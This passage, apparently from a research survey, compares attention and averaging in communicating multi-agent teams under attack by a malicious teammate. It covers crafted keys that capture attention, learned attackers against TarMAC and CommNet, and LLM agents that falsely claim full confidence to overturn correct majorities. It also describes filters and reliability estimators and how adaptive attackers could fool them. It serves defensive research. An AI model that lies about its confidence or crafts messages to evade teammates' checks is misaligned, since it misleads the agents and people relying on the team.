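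Averaging also has weaknesses. *PEANUT* (2026) inserted nodes with all-zero features and found that networks that average their neighbours resisted the attack better than networks that sum them. Switching a summing network to averaging gave it the same resistance. Nodes with non-zero features overcame that resistance, which fits the ten-message example, where a false message moved the average twice as far as an empty one.

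### What carries over to teams

Attacking as a malicious teammate is in several ways easier than attacking with a malicious patch. A TarMAC sender writes its key directly and for a single head, whereas a patch's key is computed through many layers, and different heads and layers require different keys. Large projection weights therefore matter less, because a sender that needs a higher attention score can send a key with a larger norm. The clustering of queries still matters if the sender wants to capture the attention of many receivers at once.

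A teammate's message also competes with far fewer others than an image patch does. If all honest scores are equal, a patch in one of the smaller images must score 5.3 points higher than the 196 other patches to get half of a query's attention weight. DETR's target must score 6.4 points higher than 624 others, while a message in a team of ten needs a lead of only 2.2 points.

The image attacker, however, knew much more than an insider in a team would. It had the exact image, so it could compute every query, while an insider has to estimate them. It also spent 250 to 1,000 steps refining the patch for that image. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested a random search without gradients, ViT-B kept 49.8% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the standard attack with momentum. An attacker that learns only by trial and error may therefore do far less damage than the headline figures suggest. A TarMAC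 insider falls between these cases, since it can calculate a good key for any query it can guess.

Receivers in a team depend less on attention than an image classifier's class token does. The class token has no patch of its own and learns about the image only from other tokens, whereas a car has its own view of the road, updated at every time step. The image results are therefore most relevant when the car can't see the danger itself.

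The attacker also gets more chances over time, but it has to use them well. In the classification test, any wrong label counted as a success. Harming a team usually requires a particular mistake. That is closer to the attacks that aimed for a chosen label, where the attention term gave almost no advantage. DETR is a better precedent for suppression, because the attacker only needed the model to miss objects, much as a car might miss a warning.

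Neither line of research directly tests whether attention gives one malicious sender more influence than averaging would. The image experiments let the attacker optimise its token, but they compare transformers with convolutional networks rather than with the same model using equal weights. The graph studies include averaging or something close to it, but Ma and colleagues used random noise, and Wu and colleagues changed only links. The image results make it plausible that a malicious sender could capture attention in a trained team. The graph results give a reason to expect attention to help when the bad information comes from irrelevant neighbours that aren't trying to look relevant.

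## What attacks on communicating teams have shown

A test of whether attention amplifies a compromised teammate would compare two teams trained on the same task, identical except that one combines messages with attention and the other averages them. The same attacker would then take over one member of each team. No published experiment appears to have done this with an attacker that crafts its own key, so the existing evidence comes from studies that meet only some of these conditions.

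### What would demonstrate amplification

A single damage figure for each team would not settle the question, because the attacker in an attention team can use its key, its value or both, and the results can support opposite conclusions. In the earlier example, one teammate out of ten sends a warning of +1 with a key that scores 3, and the other nine send 0 with keys that score 0. One of those nine is the attacker, whose false value is −1 and whose crafted key scores 4.

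| What the attacker changes | Receiver's input under averaging | Under attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sends 0 with an ordinary key) | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Value only | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Key only | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Key and value | 0.00 | −0.42 |

If the attacker changes only its value, attention protects the receiver. The false value removes 5% of the warning, whereas in the averaging team it cancels the warning completely. If the attacker also crafts its key, the receiver's input under attention turns negative. A study could therefore correctly find that attention makes a team more robust if its attacker left the keys unchanged, or less robust if its attacker crafted them.

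The key-only attack also checks the set-up. Averaging ignores keys, so if the attack harms the averaging team, the two teams differ in some other way.

The experimenter should also record the attention weight on the malicious message at every step, with and without the attack, because reward alone can't show whether the message captured attention. If reward falls while the weight stays near $1/N$, the message's content caused the drop.

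For the comparison to be fair, both teams need the same limits on values, since an attacker with unlimited values can shift an average as far as it likes, as in Sun and colleagues' example of the GPS coordinates. The attacker also needs a search method that doesn't stall when its weight is close to zero. And each team needs a baseline without communication, because a team that gains more from messages has more to lose. If $R$ is the team's reward, the share of the benefit that an attack destroys is

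$$F = \frac{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{silent}}} .$$

At $F = 1$ the team would do just as well without communicating, and above 1 it would do better without communicating. The raw scores also matter, because an attention team could lose more points than an averaging team and still score higher.

A less demanding test needs only one team. The experimenter runs the full attack but gives the malicious message the attention weight it would have received with the sender's honest key. If most of the damage disappears, the crafted key caused that part of the damage. Lovisotto and colleagues ran a similar test by restoring a single image token, though this replaced both the key and the value.

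A third team, using Vijay and colleagues' independent sigmoid weights, would separate the effect of suppression from that of false content, because a crafted key can't reduce the weight on other senders' messages there. False content can still do harm, especially when the honest messages have low weights. If ten honest messages each have the value +1 and a weight of 0.5, the input is 5. Replacing one of them with a false message of value −1 and a weight of 1 lowers the input to 3.5. If the honest weights are only 0.1, the same replacement lowers it from 1 to −0.1. A key-only attack that harms the softmax team but not the sigmoid team would show that suppression causes the damage.

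Most of the parts for such an experiment already exist. Das and colleagues compared attention with averaging in a predator-prey test with IC3Net, and *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* makes a similar comparison in teams of StarCraft units. On a particularly hard map, teams using attention won more often than teams using averaging, however many hops the messages travelled. On two other maps, attention had an advantage only when messages travelled one hop, and averaging did about as well once they could travel at least half as many hops as there were agents. None of these comparisons included an attacker.

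### The closest published comparison

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the swap, a test of free-riding. Six agents share a resource that arrives one unit at a time. At every step, each agent either claims the unit or yields. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If two or more agents claim it, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to whoever has the least. Cooperative agents do best by taking turns, but a selfish agent can exploit them by always claiming.

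The cooperators have to notice a free-rider and contest its claims often enough that it gains nothing by cheating. The worst-off agent gains by contesting, because it gets $(1-c)/2$ of the unit instead of nothing, but if everyone always contests, the team wastes most of the resource. Each agent therefore attends over six numbers about every agent, including how much that agent has collected so far and how often it has claimed.

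Savcı measured exploitation by freezing the trained team and training a new agent to take as much of the resource as it could. The score is the new agent's share divided by its fair share, so in a team of six, 1 is fair and 6 means it took everything. With attention, the agent scored 1.37, which is 23% of the resource compared with a fair share of 17%. With plain averaging in place of attention and the same training, it scored 1.78, or 30%, so averaging gave the agent more influence here.

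This is evidence against a general claim that attention favours the bad agent, but it bears only weakly on crafted keys. The free-rider never sends a message. Its key comes from its public record, so it can change the key only by behaving differently and giving up some of the resource, whereas a TarMAC sender can change its key without giving up anything. The trained free-riders did adapt their behaviour. In two of the settings, they claimed almost nothing for the first three quarters of an episode and then claimed about 65% of the time in the last quarter, when the team had little time left to punish them.

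The cooperators had also trained against a growing pool of free-riders, whereas TarMAC's agents train only with honest teammates. That training mattered at least as much as the choice between attention and averaging. Attention teams trained only against a fixed opponent scored between 1.90 and 2.24, worse than the averaging team. The gap between 1.37 and 1.78 is also not large compared with the variation between runs. At one level of waste, the 95% interval for the attention team's average ran from 1.25 to 1.85.

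### A learned attacker against TarMAC and CommNet

Xue and colleagues attacked both of the systems that matter most here. They trained each team normally, picked one agent at random and gave it an extra network that produces a harmful vector $\delta$. The captured agent combines this with the message $m^{\text{out}}$ that it would honestly have sent, in one of two ways:

$$m^{\text{adv}} = m^{\text{out}} + \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad m^{\text{adv}} = (1-\omega)\,m^{\text{out}} + \omega\,\delta .$$

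The extra network learned by reinforcement, with the team's losses as its reward. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

| TarMAC's success rate in the traffic junction | No attack | Under attack | With a message filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one junction, up to 5 cars | 99.9% | 87.2% ± 4.7 | 96.4% ± 1.4 |
| Hard: four junctions, up to 20 cars | 94.9% | 88.8% ± 7.3 | 93.2% ± 8.1 |

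On the easy map, failures rose from about one episode in a thousand to one in eight. On the hard map, the 95% interval for the success rate under attack runs from 81.5% to 96.0%. That range includes the success rate without an attack, so these five runs don't establish that the attack had any effect. One attacker among twenty may have less influence than one among five, but the larger task may also have been harder for the learned attacker to search.

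CommNet, which averages its messages, was tested against the attack in a different game. Three predators hunt six prey on a 7×7 grid, and at least two predators have to attempt a catch together. The attack cut the team's return by 40% in one version of the game and by 33% in another that penalises failed catches.

These figures don't show that averaging is the more fragile of the two. A 40% fall in return and a 12.7-point fall in success rate measure different things. With only three predators, averaging already gives the attacker at least a third of the weight in the averaged message each teammate receives. Xue and colleagues also stopped training the attacker once the return reached a preset level, 23 in one version and 20 in the other, to move on to training a defence. The falls of 40% and 33% therefore depend on where they stopped, and the attacker might have done more damage with further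 training.

Their paper also doesn't state whether the attacker changed TarMAC's keys. The equations add $\delta$ to "the message", and a TarMAC message contains both a key and a value, so the natural reading is that both changed, but an implementation that changed only the values would fit the description equally well. They don't report attention weights, which would have settled this. If the keys stayed honest, the experiment corresponds to the value-only row of the table above, where attention can make a team look safer than it is.

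If the attacker did change the keys, it may still have found poor ones. It learned only from the team's reward, which barely responds to a key whose weight is close to zero. Blending would have made the search harder still. The score is linear in the key, so a blended message scores

$$s^{\text{adv}} = (1-\omega)\,s^{\text{out}} + \omega\,s^{\delta} .$$

With $\omega = 0.5$ and an honest score of 0, the key part of $\delta$ has to score 8 for the message to score 4. CommNet's training curves suggest how much an attacker of this kind has to search. At the start of training, when the attacker was sending little more than random noise, the team's return hardly changed.

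The attacker was penalized for straying from the honest message, but the penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it probably didn't constrain the attacker much. In a StarCraft example that Xue and colleagues examined, the malicious messages looked quite different from the honest ones and changed which action a teammate considered best. That team used NDQ, a system that learns to send short messages and has no attention over senders. Its win rate also fell sharply under attack, so a communicating team can be vulnerable without attention.

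Without a baseline for silent cars, it is hard to say how much of TarMAC's benefit the attack destroyed. Putting the success rates of Das and colleagues' silent cars into the formula for $F$ gives an estimated loss of about 85% of the benefit on the easy map and 30% on the hard one. These estimates are rough at best, since results on this benchmark vary widely between papers.

The filter in the last column of the table works in two stages. A detector estimates which incoming messages are malicious, and a second network replaces those with a reconstruction of what an honest sender would have sent. Tests that disabled one stage at a time showed that both were necessary. The filter recovered most of TarMAC's losses, but only against the attacker it had trained on. When Xue and colleagues froze CommNet's filter and retrained the attacker, the team's return fell by about 30% in one version and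 20% in the other. Any comparison of attention with averaging would need to let the attacker adapt in the same way.

Training the filter against a population of attackers then modestly raised TarMAC's expected return, from −4.24 to −4.08 on the easy map and from −9.80 to −9.33 on the hard one.

Later work hasn't filled the gap. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* uses TarMAC as an undefended baseline, next to three defended systems. Hu and colleagues assume a threat closer to this one. Their attackers include hijacked teammates that broadcast forged messages under their real identities, and the team being defended weights senders by a softmax. The module that checks incoming messages scales queries and keys to a standard length, so that no vector gets excessive attention because of its size. As with the similar scaling in the Qwen3 models, a key of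 normal length could still draw more attention by aligning more closely with the query.

Hu and colleagues report that the team stayed robust to several kinds of manipulation. The same module also compares each message with a prediction of the sender's state and with what other teammates report, so it is hard to tell from this result how much the standard length contributed.

### Influential senders and larger teams

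Some senders can matter more than others for reasons other than attention. Learned communication can become unbalanced, with a few channels carrying most of what the team needs, and the team may then break down when one of those channels fails. To exploit this, an adversary has to take over or jam a sender that already matters. Capture is a different danger because a crafted key can make an unimportant sender important.

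An obvious remedy is to train the team against an attacker until it spreads its communication more evenly. If the team then withstood attacks better, the reason could be that its communication was less concentrated, or that the training had given receivers practice in coping with bad messages. A more informative test would be to spread the attention weights without exposing the team to attacks, as Zhai and colleagues do with an extra training term, and then attack the team.

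Standen and colleagues have the most detailed results on which message an attacker should target. Their attacker knows the victim's network and computes how sensitive a chosen measure of harm, $L$, is to each incoming message. Sender $j$'s message to receiver $i$ gets the rank

$$P(i, j) = \sum_{k} \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right| ,$$

where $k$ runs over the numbers in the message. The attacker alters the messages with the highest totals. Over five environments, two communication systems and three attack rates, this did at least about as well as choosing messages at random in 29 of 30 cases.

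Attacking the top-ranked messages often did about as much damage as attacking random ones, and the gains varied a lot. In one predator-prey game, frequent attacks lowered the team's return from 35.6 to 17.1 when they targeted the top-ranked messages and to 20.8 when they targeted random ones. On the large traffic junction, the choice of message made almost no difference. With attacks on about half the steps, the return fell from −28 to −218 for top-ranked messages and to −228 for random ones. The attacker's goal mattered far more. When it tried to make the victim take any different action, instead of a bad one, the return stayed near −31.

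Neither system in these experiments uses attention. In one, agents share their complete observations, and in the other, RIAL, each agent sends one of four symbols. The predator-prey result therefore shows that messages can differ in influence without attention, and that an attacker can exploit the difference.

RIAL looked very robust to altered messages, but the attacks tested could not turn one of its symbols into another. On the large junction, the worst attack lowered its usual return only from −25.8 to −32.8. The attacker could move a message by a distance of at most 1, and RIAL's four symbols are the corners of a square with sides of length 2, so an altered message could get no more than halfway to the next symbol. A malicious teammate could send a different symbol, and RIAL may not resist that. Standen and colleagues note that rounding every message to the nearest legal symbol would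 remove small changes, so an attacker could only replace one symbol with another.

Their ranking could mislead in an attention team, because the gradients through a message's key and value are both weak when its attention weight is low. A sender that the receiver almost ignores therefore gets a low rank, even if a better key would let it take most of that receiver's attention. The ranking measures current influence, so it can understate the danger from a malicious teammate, which depends on how much influence it could gain.

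Team size should also affect the two designs differently. In teams that share the intermediate representations of their neural networks, an adversarial message that is hard to tell from a normal one can do severe damage, but the damage decreases as the number of honest agents grows. Averaging or attention with a limit on scores would produce that pattern. An attacker that can change its message only slightly can raise its score only slightly, so its weight shrinks as the team grows. This result gives little reassurance about an attacker that can lengthen its key to make up for a larger team.

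### Language models that report their own confidence

Teams of language models are a clear example of senders setting the weight of their own messages. The models exchange written answers over several rounds. In one method, CP-WBFT, each agent attaches a confidence score to its answer, and the method favours the answers with the highest scores. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. In fault-tolerant computing, a "Byzantine" member is one that may behave in any way.

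Most of their teams had seven members: four strong models, two weaker ones and one adversary. The adversary gave poor answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. Lee and colleagues compared CP-WBFT with their own method, in which each receiver uses its own model to score the answers it receives and ignores the senders' claimed confidence. The receiver drops up to three answers that score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of all agents, adversaries included, before and after they talked in a fully connected team.

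| Test | Senders report confidence | Receivers score the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions (GPT-5, GPT-4o) | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| MATH, 100 problems (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5) | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| MATH-500 (small Qwen models) | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| AIME 2025 (Qwen reasoning models) | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT-25 (GPT-5.6-sol, three adversaries) | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

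In the last row, the four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion and the three adversaries solved none, so the average accuracy was four sevenths. A majority vote with equal weights would have been right every time. After the agents exchanged answers and confidence scores, the majority was right on 10% of the problems.

In the commonsense test, which had only one adversary, the seven agents began with 145 correct answers to 30 questions, all from the six honest agents. Each question had at most six correct answers, so at least 19 questions must have had four or more. A majority vote would have got those 19 right, whereas under CP-WBFT the majority was right on five.

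These calculations come close to the swap that is missing for TarMAC, because they change only the weighting and keep the task, the team and the adversary's answers the same. An agent with a seventh of the votes can't overturn four correct teammates, but it can if it sets the weight of its own answer.

Adding honest agents didn't weaken this attack. On a set of 30 MATH problems, one adversary lowered accuracy by 25 points in a team of seven and by 32 points in a team of nine that had two more strong agents. When Lee and colleagues replaced both weak agents in the team of seven with adversaries, accuracy fell by 15 points and ended slightly higher than with one adversary. This is consistent with capture, since an agent that already dominates would gain little from allies. These comparisons are only suggestive, because they used only 30 problems and each team had a different mix of agents.

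Limiting which agents received the adversary's messages helped in some tests. In a sparser network, commonsense accuracy under CP-WBFT fell to 37.1% instead of 14.3%, and AIME accuracy fell to 21.0% instead of zero. On HMMT-25, with three adversaries, the sparser network made no difference.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of the false confidence score. Every adversary gave poor answers with a confidence of 1.0, and no team included an adversary that gave the same answers with an honest score. Part of the damage could come from honest models that were confidently wrong, because CP-WBFT would also give more weight to their answers. The success of receiver scoring doesn't show how much of the damage the false scores caused, because that method also discards answers and lets an agent keep its own.

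Unlike an attention key, a confidence score is a single number that means the same to every receiver. All receivers therefore rank the senders alike, as in the original graph attention, and the adversary doesn't have to estimate anyone's query. A malicious TarMAC sender has a harder task if its teammates' queries differ. But confidence is capped at 1.0, which an honest agent can match, while TarMAC's keys have no stated limit.

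Receiver scoring works here because a language model can often check an answer it receives by following the reasoning or solving the problem again. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on this ability, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong. A car approaching a junction it can't see into has much less information with which to check a teammate's report that the road is clear.

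## When attention reduces a bad teammate's influence

Attention can also give a bad teammate less weight than averaging would. If a receiver in a team of ten gives a broken sender 1% of its attention, that sender has a tenth of the influence it would have under averaging. Attention could protect a team better than averaging if receivers can tell which sender to ignore.

### Learning to ignore noise

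Gu, Geng and Lan (2021), in *Attention-Based Fault-Tolerant Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trained teams of three agents to cover three landmarks. Only one "gifted" agent saw where the landmarks were. The other two had faulty sensors that gave them noisy positions, and they didn't know these were wrong. In the fixed version, the same agent was always gifted. In the alternating version, the gifted agent could change between episodes, and in the dynamic version, it was whichever agent was closest to the centre of the map.

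Their system, FT-Attn, has four attention heads that compare queries with keys much as TarMAC does, except that an agent can't attend to itself. The table gives average rewards over 1,000 test episodes, where closer to zero is better.

| | Fixed | Alternating | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared (MADDPG) | −54.0 | −58.7 | −63.4 |
| Everything shared, no filter | −40.0 | −51.4 | −61.0 |
| Learned choice of one source (MADDPG-M) | −39.7 | −43.3 | −43.9 |
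| FT-Attn | −40.9 | −43.3 | −42.5 |
| Correct source fixed in advance | −39.3 | −43.4 | −41.3 |

In the dynamic version, sharing everything was hardly better than sharing nothing, while FT-Attn came within about a point of the team that always used the correct source. Its faulty agents gave the gifted agent their largest weight 92% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess between two teammates. MADDPG-M, which has no attention, did almost as well as FT-Attn, so most of the gain came from selecting a source rather than from attention itself.

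The attention plots show the same selectivity. The entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, started at 0.69, the value for two equal weights. It fell during training, mainly in two of the four heads. In teams of five, agents gave more weight to gifted teammates than to faulty ones and also distinguished among the gifted. The effect on reward was smaller in these teams. With four faulty agents, FT-Attn scored −67.0 and unfiltered sharing scored −69.7.

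A malicious sender would be a different test. FT-Attn's attention is part of the critic, which evaluates actions during training. According to the training equations, each agent then acts on its own observation alone, so a compromised agent would have no attention to capture at run time. (Another passage defines the policy over all agents' observations, and it is hard to see how an agent with false landmark positions could find the landmarks otherwise.)

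The faults were also random noise that the agents encountered throughout training, and a noisy agent didn't choose its key. In the dynamic version, the critic could learn to rely on whichever agent was nearest the centre, a cue that the noise didn't affect. An attacker that chose its own key could copy the key an agent at the centre would send.

*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei et al., 2024) puts attention in the networks that choose actions as well as in the critic, so it also operates at run time. The faulty agents stop moving, observing and communicating. The critic receives a placeholder instead of a failed agent's observation, and each teammate's input labels its link to that agent as faulty. The attention layers learn how much a failed teammate still matters at each stage of the task. They don't have to detect the failure from messages because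 it is labeled, which a malicious sender wouldn't be.

Selective communication can fail badly when training includes no bad messages. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked T2MAC, in which agents choose their partners by the estimated strength and relevance of each link. In a StarCraft task, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning cut T2MAC's win rate from 81.2% to 27.8%. Random messages within the valid range cut it to 32.1%, and in a traffic junction task they did slightly more damage than the trained attacker. These results show that selecting messages doesn't guarantee that a team will ignore random ones. They don't measure what a crafted key can do, because T2MAC is a different system from TarMAC.

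### Weights based on agreement

Mitchell and colleagues compute their confidence weights instead of learning them. Each agent encodes its observation as a probability distribution over a few hidden variables and sends that distribution as its message. The researchers fit a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to honest observations beforehand and use it to predict how closely two agents' encodings should match given their relative positions.

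To find the probability that sender $i$ is truthful, which serves as its weight, receiver $j$ compares hypotheses $h$ about who is lying. Bayes' theorem gives each one a probability, and the weight is the total for those in which $i$ is truthful:

$$w_{ji} = \sum_{h:\, i\ \text{truthful}} P(h \mid \text{messages}), \qquad P(h \mid \text{messages}) \propto P(\text{messages} \mid h)\,P(h) .$$

A simplified case shows how this limits a liar's influence. Suppose each agent's view is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, and neighbours' views have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver is sure that two neighbours are honest, and both report +1. It starts out 90% confident that a third is honest. If the third is lying, it reports an independent draw from the same distribution.

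| Third neighbour's report | Weight | Weight × report |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 97% | 0.97 |
| +0.5 | 93% | 0.47 |
| 0 | 53% | 0 |
| −0.2 | 22% | −0.04 |
| −1 | 0.01% | −0.0001 |

A lie of −1 would contribute −1 to the receiver's sum without the attention weights, but with them no report can contribute less than about −0.04, because a lie's weight falls faster than its size grows. The attacker controls only its own message, not the other two teammates' reports.

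Unlike softmax weights, these weights also aren't normalized against each other. Each one lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the share the message would have had anyway, so no sender can gain more than its ordinary influence. But a lie can still lower an honest teammate's weight. If only two agents can see the same area and they disagree, the receiver can't tell which is lying.

The protection depends on overlap. If the correlation in the example were zero, honest and false reports would follow the same distribution, and the weight would stay at 90% whatever the third neighbour sent. An agent alone at the far end of the map gets nearly full weight whether it is honest or not.

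### One liar among six

Mitchell and colleagues first tested the weights on a task without movement. Six agents each saw a 9×9 patch of a 32×32 photograph and had to decide whether it showed an aeroplane or a car. Without confidence weights, the agents averaged one another's processed messages. The table compares this averaging with three filters at the levels of attacker knowledge described earlier.

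| Accuracy (%) | No liar | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 75.0 | 50.2 | 54.9 | Same as naive |
| Limit on message size | 72.0 | 72.3 | 56.3 | – |
| Each message plausible by itself | 74.5 | 73.3 | – | 54.0 |
| Messages agree with one another | 76.2 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 63.5 |

The first row shows that averaging is not always a safe baseline. A single liar with a sixth of the weight brought the team's performance close to the 50% expected from guessing, even when its messages stayed within the range of honest ones. Limiting one sender's share of the weight doesn't limit the damage if the honest evidence is so weak that a small change can reverse the decision.

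The lower rows show how much the agreement check adds. The omniscient attacker in the third row and the cautious one in the fourth are the same agent. It reduced the team's accuracy to 54.0% when receivers judged each message separately, but only to 73.5% when they compared messages. An attacker trained against the comparison reduced accuracy to 63.5%.

The filter also has to allow for enough liars. In teams of eight with two liars, accuracy was 57.8% when the filter was set to allow for at most one liar, and 74.8% when it was set to allow for two.

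In the second experiment, six agents tried to visit every open cell of a 24×24 grid as quickly as possible. One agent then learned to maximise its own coverage and could mislead the rest. The table shows the share of the open area covered by step 58, when an ideal team would have finished. The whole-team figures include cells covered by the selfish agent.

| Area covered (%) | Whole team | Each honest agent | Selfish agent |
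|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, no communication | 45.9 ± 11 | 7.6 | – |
| All honest, no weights | 71.9 ± 7 | 12.0 | – |
| All honest, with weights | 70.4 ± 7 | 11.7 | – |
| Naive attacker, no weights | 44.5 ± 10 | 5.8 | 15.7 |
| Naive attacker, with weights | 64.9 ± 7 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Omniscient attacker, no weights | 52.6 ± 7 | 7.4 | 15.4 |
| Omniscient attacker, with weights | 56.5 ± 7 | 8.3 | 15.1 |

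Against the naive attacker, the weights nearly restored the honest agents' performance. Most of the remaining loss came from the attacker's own poor coverage once it could no longer mislead the others. Against the omniscient attacker, the honest agents covered 8.3% each, slightly more than the 7.6% they covered without communicating. By the measure $F$ from the previous section, this attacker destroyed about four fifths of the benefit of communication. Some of that loss may come from its movements, since it competed with the honest agents for the same cells.

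Under the strongest attack on each system, the team's total was 44.5% without the attention weights and 56.5% with them, so the weights recovered 12 of the 27 points that an attacker could take from an unprotected team. Against the omniscient attacker, turning on the weights raised the total by only 3.9 points, which is small compared with the spread between episodes. That figure understates the weights' value because this attacker had trained against them and did less damage than the naive attacker even when they were off.

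A better-trained attacker might do more damage. Training penalized the selfish agent for straying from honest messages, and every agent was within range of every other, which Mitchell and colleagues say made manipulation harder to learn. They also point out that a filter can't reliably catch every adversary while leaving honest teams almost unaffected, because a capable adversary can send messages arbitrarily close to honest ones.

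Replacing the sum with a median, another common defence, reduced an honest team's coverage far more, to 50.9%, only five points above that of a team without communication. The median removed useful reports along with false ones.

### Judging messages by the receiver's own history

A receiver can also check messages against what it has already seen. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* gives the example of an agent that hears the target is at (1,1) when it has already searched there and found nothing. The paper's system, ADMAC, builds such checks into the way an agent chooses actions:

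$$v_j = b(h_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ji}\, f(o_j, m_i)$$

Here $h_j$ is the receiver's memory of its own observations, and $b(h_j)$ gives a preference score for each possible action. The function $f$ computes further action scores from each message and the current observation $o_j$. A separate network, the reliability estimator, takes $h_j$, $o_j$ and the message as input and outputs a weight $w_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. A softmax over actions, not over senders, converts the total scores into probabilities.

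Suppose a car has no preference of its own between braking and driving on. An honest warning adds 2 to the score for braking, which gives braking a probability of 88%. A lie that adds 2 to the score for driving on lowers that probability to 50% if it gets full weight, but only to 83% if the estimator gives it a weight of 0.2. Here, as in Mitchell and colleagues' system, the weights don't have to sum to one, so a false message can oppose the warning but can't reduce its weight.

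The estimator learns from about 300,000 labelled examples. Some contain ordinary messages, and others contain random replacements or messages that an attacker optimised by gradient to make the best action less likely. A message counts as reliable if it favours the action that the receiver would have chosen with no messages altered. Because this criterion tests usefulness rather than truth, a false report can count as reliable and a true one as unreliable.

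The experiments compared ADMAC with three other systems in three tasks, in which five agents had to find or collect targets. Each message had some probability of being altered, so the attack was not confined to one sender. The attacker added random noise, chose the most harmful of ten random messages, or followed the gradient for one large step or five smaller ones.

Random noise did the least harm to TarMAC, which had no defence. Adversarial training, in which agents practise against attacks, made teams faster than TarMAC under the stronger attacks but slightly slower without an attack. Sun and colleagues' defence, the message ensemble, takes the consensus of many random subsets of messages. It gave some protection, but teams using it were slow even without an attack because a consensus discards information that only one agent has. ADMAC performed best overall, and in one task it also beat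 TarMAC without an attack.

In another experiment, ADMAC ran without its reliability estimator, so every message had a weight of 1. With 30% of messages altered, this version was sometimes slightly more robust than TarMAC. This is one of the few comparisons between attention and equal weights under attack, and attention had no clear advantage. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the two systems also process messages differently. The estimator provided most of ADMAC's protection, and a hypothetical estimator that never misclassified a message did even better.

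### Attacks that target the check itself

The ADMAC tests used different attacks from those used to train the estimator, which counts in ADMAC's favour. But the stated aim of the test attacks was to make the receiver's best action less likely, and the paper doesn't specify whether the gradient attacks also accounted for the estimator's response. An adaptive attacker would look for a message that gets a high reliability weight and carries a harmful recommendation.

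A malicious insider would be well placed to find a message that fools ADMAC's estimator. The agents share the estimator's parameters, so a captured agent has a copy of the network that will evaluate its messages. It would still have to guess the receiver's memory and observation, just as an attacker on TarMAC has to guess the query. But there is little reason to expect the estimator to be immune, since Xue and colleagues' filter lost much of its benefit when they retrained the attacker against it, and Mitchell and colleagues' omniscient agent did far more harm than their cautious one.

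The estimator is also weakest on the messages that matter most, which are those with unique information. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* acknowledges that the reliability of such messages is hard to judge, for example when a teammate reports on a road the receiver has never seen.

Hu and colleagues' verifier combines both kinds of evidence. It first scores each message against the receiver's history, then refines that score by attending to the other messages. To keep one suspicious message from raising the trust score of another, it adds the logarithm of each message's own trust score $w$ to its attention score $s$, which multiplies $e^s$ by $w$.

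If attention scores are unbounded, a sender can overcome a low trust score inside the softmax by raising its attention score. A sender with $w = 0.01$ needs 4.6 more points of attention score to cancel the penalty. In the TarMAC example, where an aligned key of ordinary length scores 4, a key just over twice as long would be enough. Hu and colleagues prevent this by scaling queries and keys. Their verifier also rejects any message whose final trust score is below 0.5 and replaces it with a prediction.

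They tested the verifier in a StarCraft task in which 90% of honest messages were lost and the team won 52.5% of games without an attack. The verifier recovered much of the performance lost to the attacks, even when an adversary had hijacked entire agents, a situation it hadn't trained on. But each type of attack had its own specially trained verifier, and none of the attacks was designed to get past it. When the attacker changed only 10 of a message's 33 fields, the team sometimes did better without the verifier, since rejecting a mostly true message was worse than using it.

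### Looking for faulty agents in communication masks

If training teaches agents to avoid unreliable teammates, the agents' communication patterns might reveal which teammates are faulty. *BARD-MARL* tests a version of this idea on simulated traffic lights. The controllers use BayesG, a system in which each agent learns a mask that gives the probability of using each link to a neighbour. The detector measures how far these probabilities are from an expected value of 20% and flags large differences as suspicious.

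The results below are AUC scores, which give the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Average AUC over four types of fault | 25 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Masks only | 0.467 | 0.340 |
| Behaviour only | 0.579 | 0.701 |
| Both | 0.581 | 0.727 |

The masks did poorly by themselves. With 25 agents, they were useful when the fault inverted an agent's observations (0.719) but much worse than guessing when the fault locked a traffic light into one action (0.289). With 100 agents, they scored about 0.34 for every type of fault, so faulty agents tended to look less suspicious than honest ones. Adding the masks to the behavioural evidence helped a little with 100 agents.

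This is only weak evidence about malicious messages, because the faults changed what agents observed or did, and BayesG wasn't trained with those faults. The detector also examined each suspect's own mask, which shows whom the suspect listens to, not whether its neighbours had stopped listening to it. Cutting the links to flagged agents didn't reliably improve traffic, and in one case it made traffic worse by a statistically significant amount.

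### What separates damping from amplification

A team that copes well with faults can still be open to attack because the two threats test different quantities. Let $\alpha(m)$ be the weight a receiver gives to message $m$, and $H(m)$ the harm that the message does per unit of weight. Training with random faults reduces the average of $\alpha(m)H(m)$ over the faults that occur. A malicious sender looks for the maximum over every message the channel allows. Attention limits that sender more than averaging does only if

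$$\max_m \alpha(m)\,H(m) \;<\; \frac{1}{N}\max_m H(m) .$$

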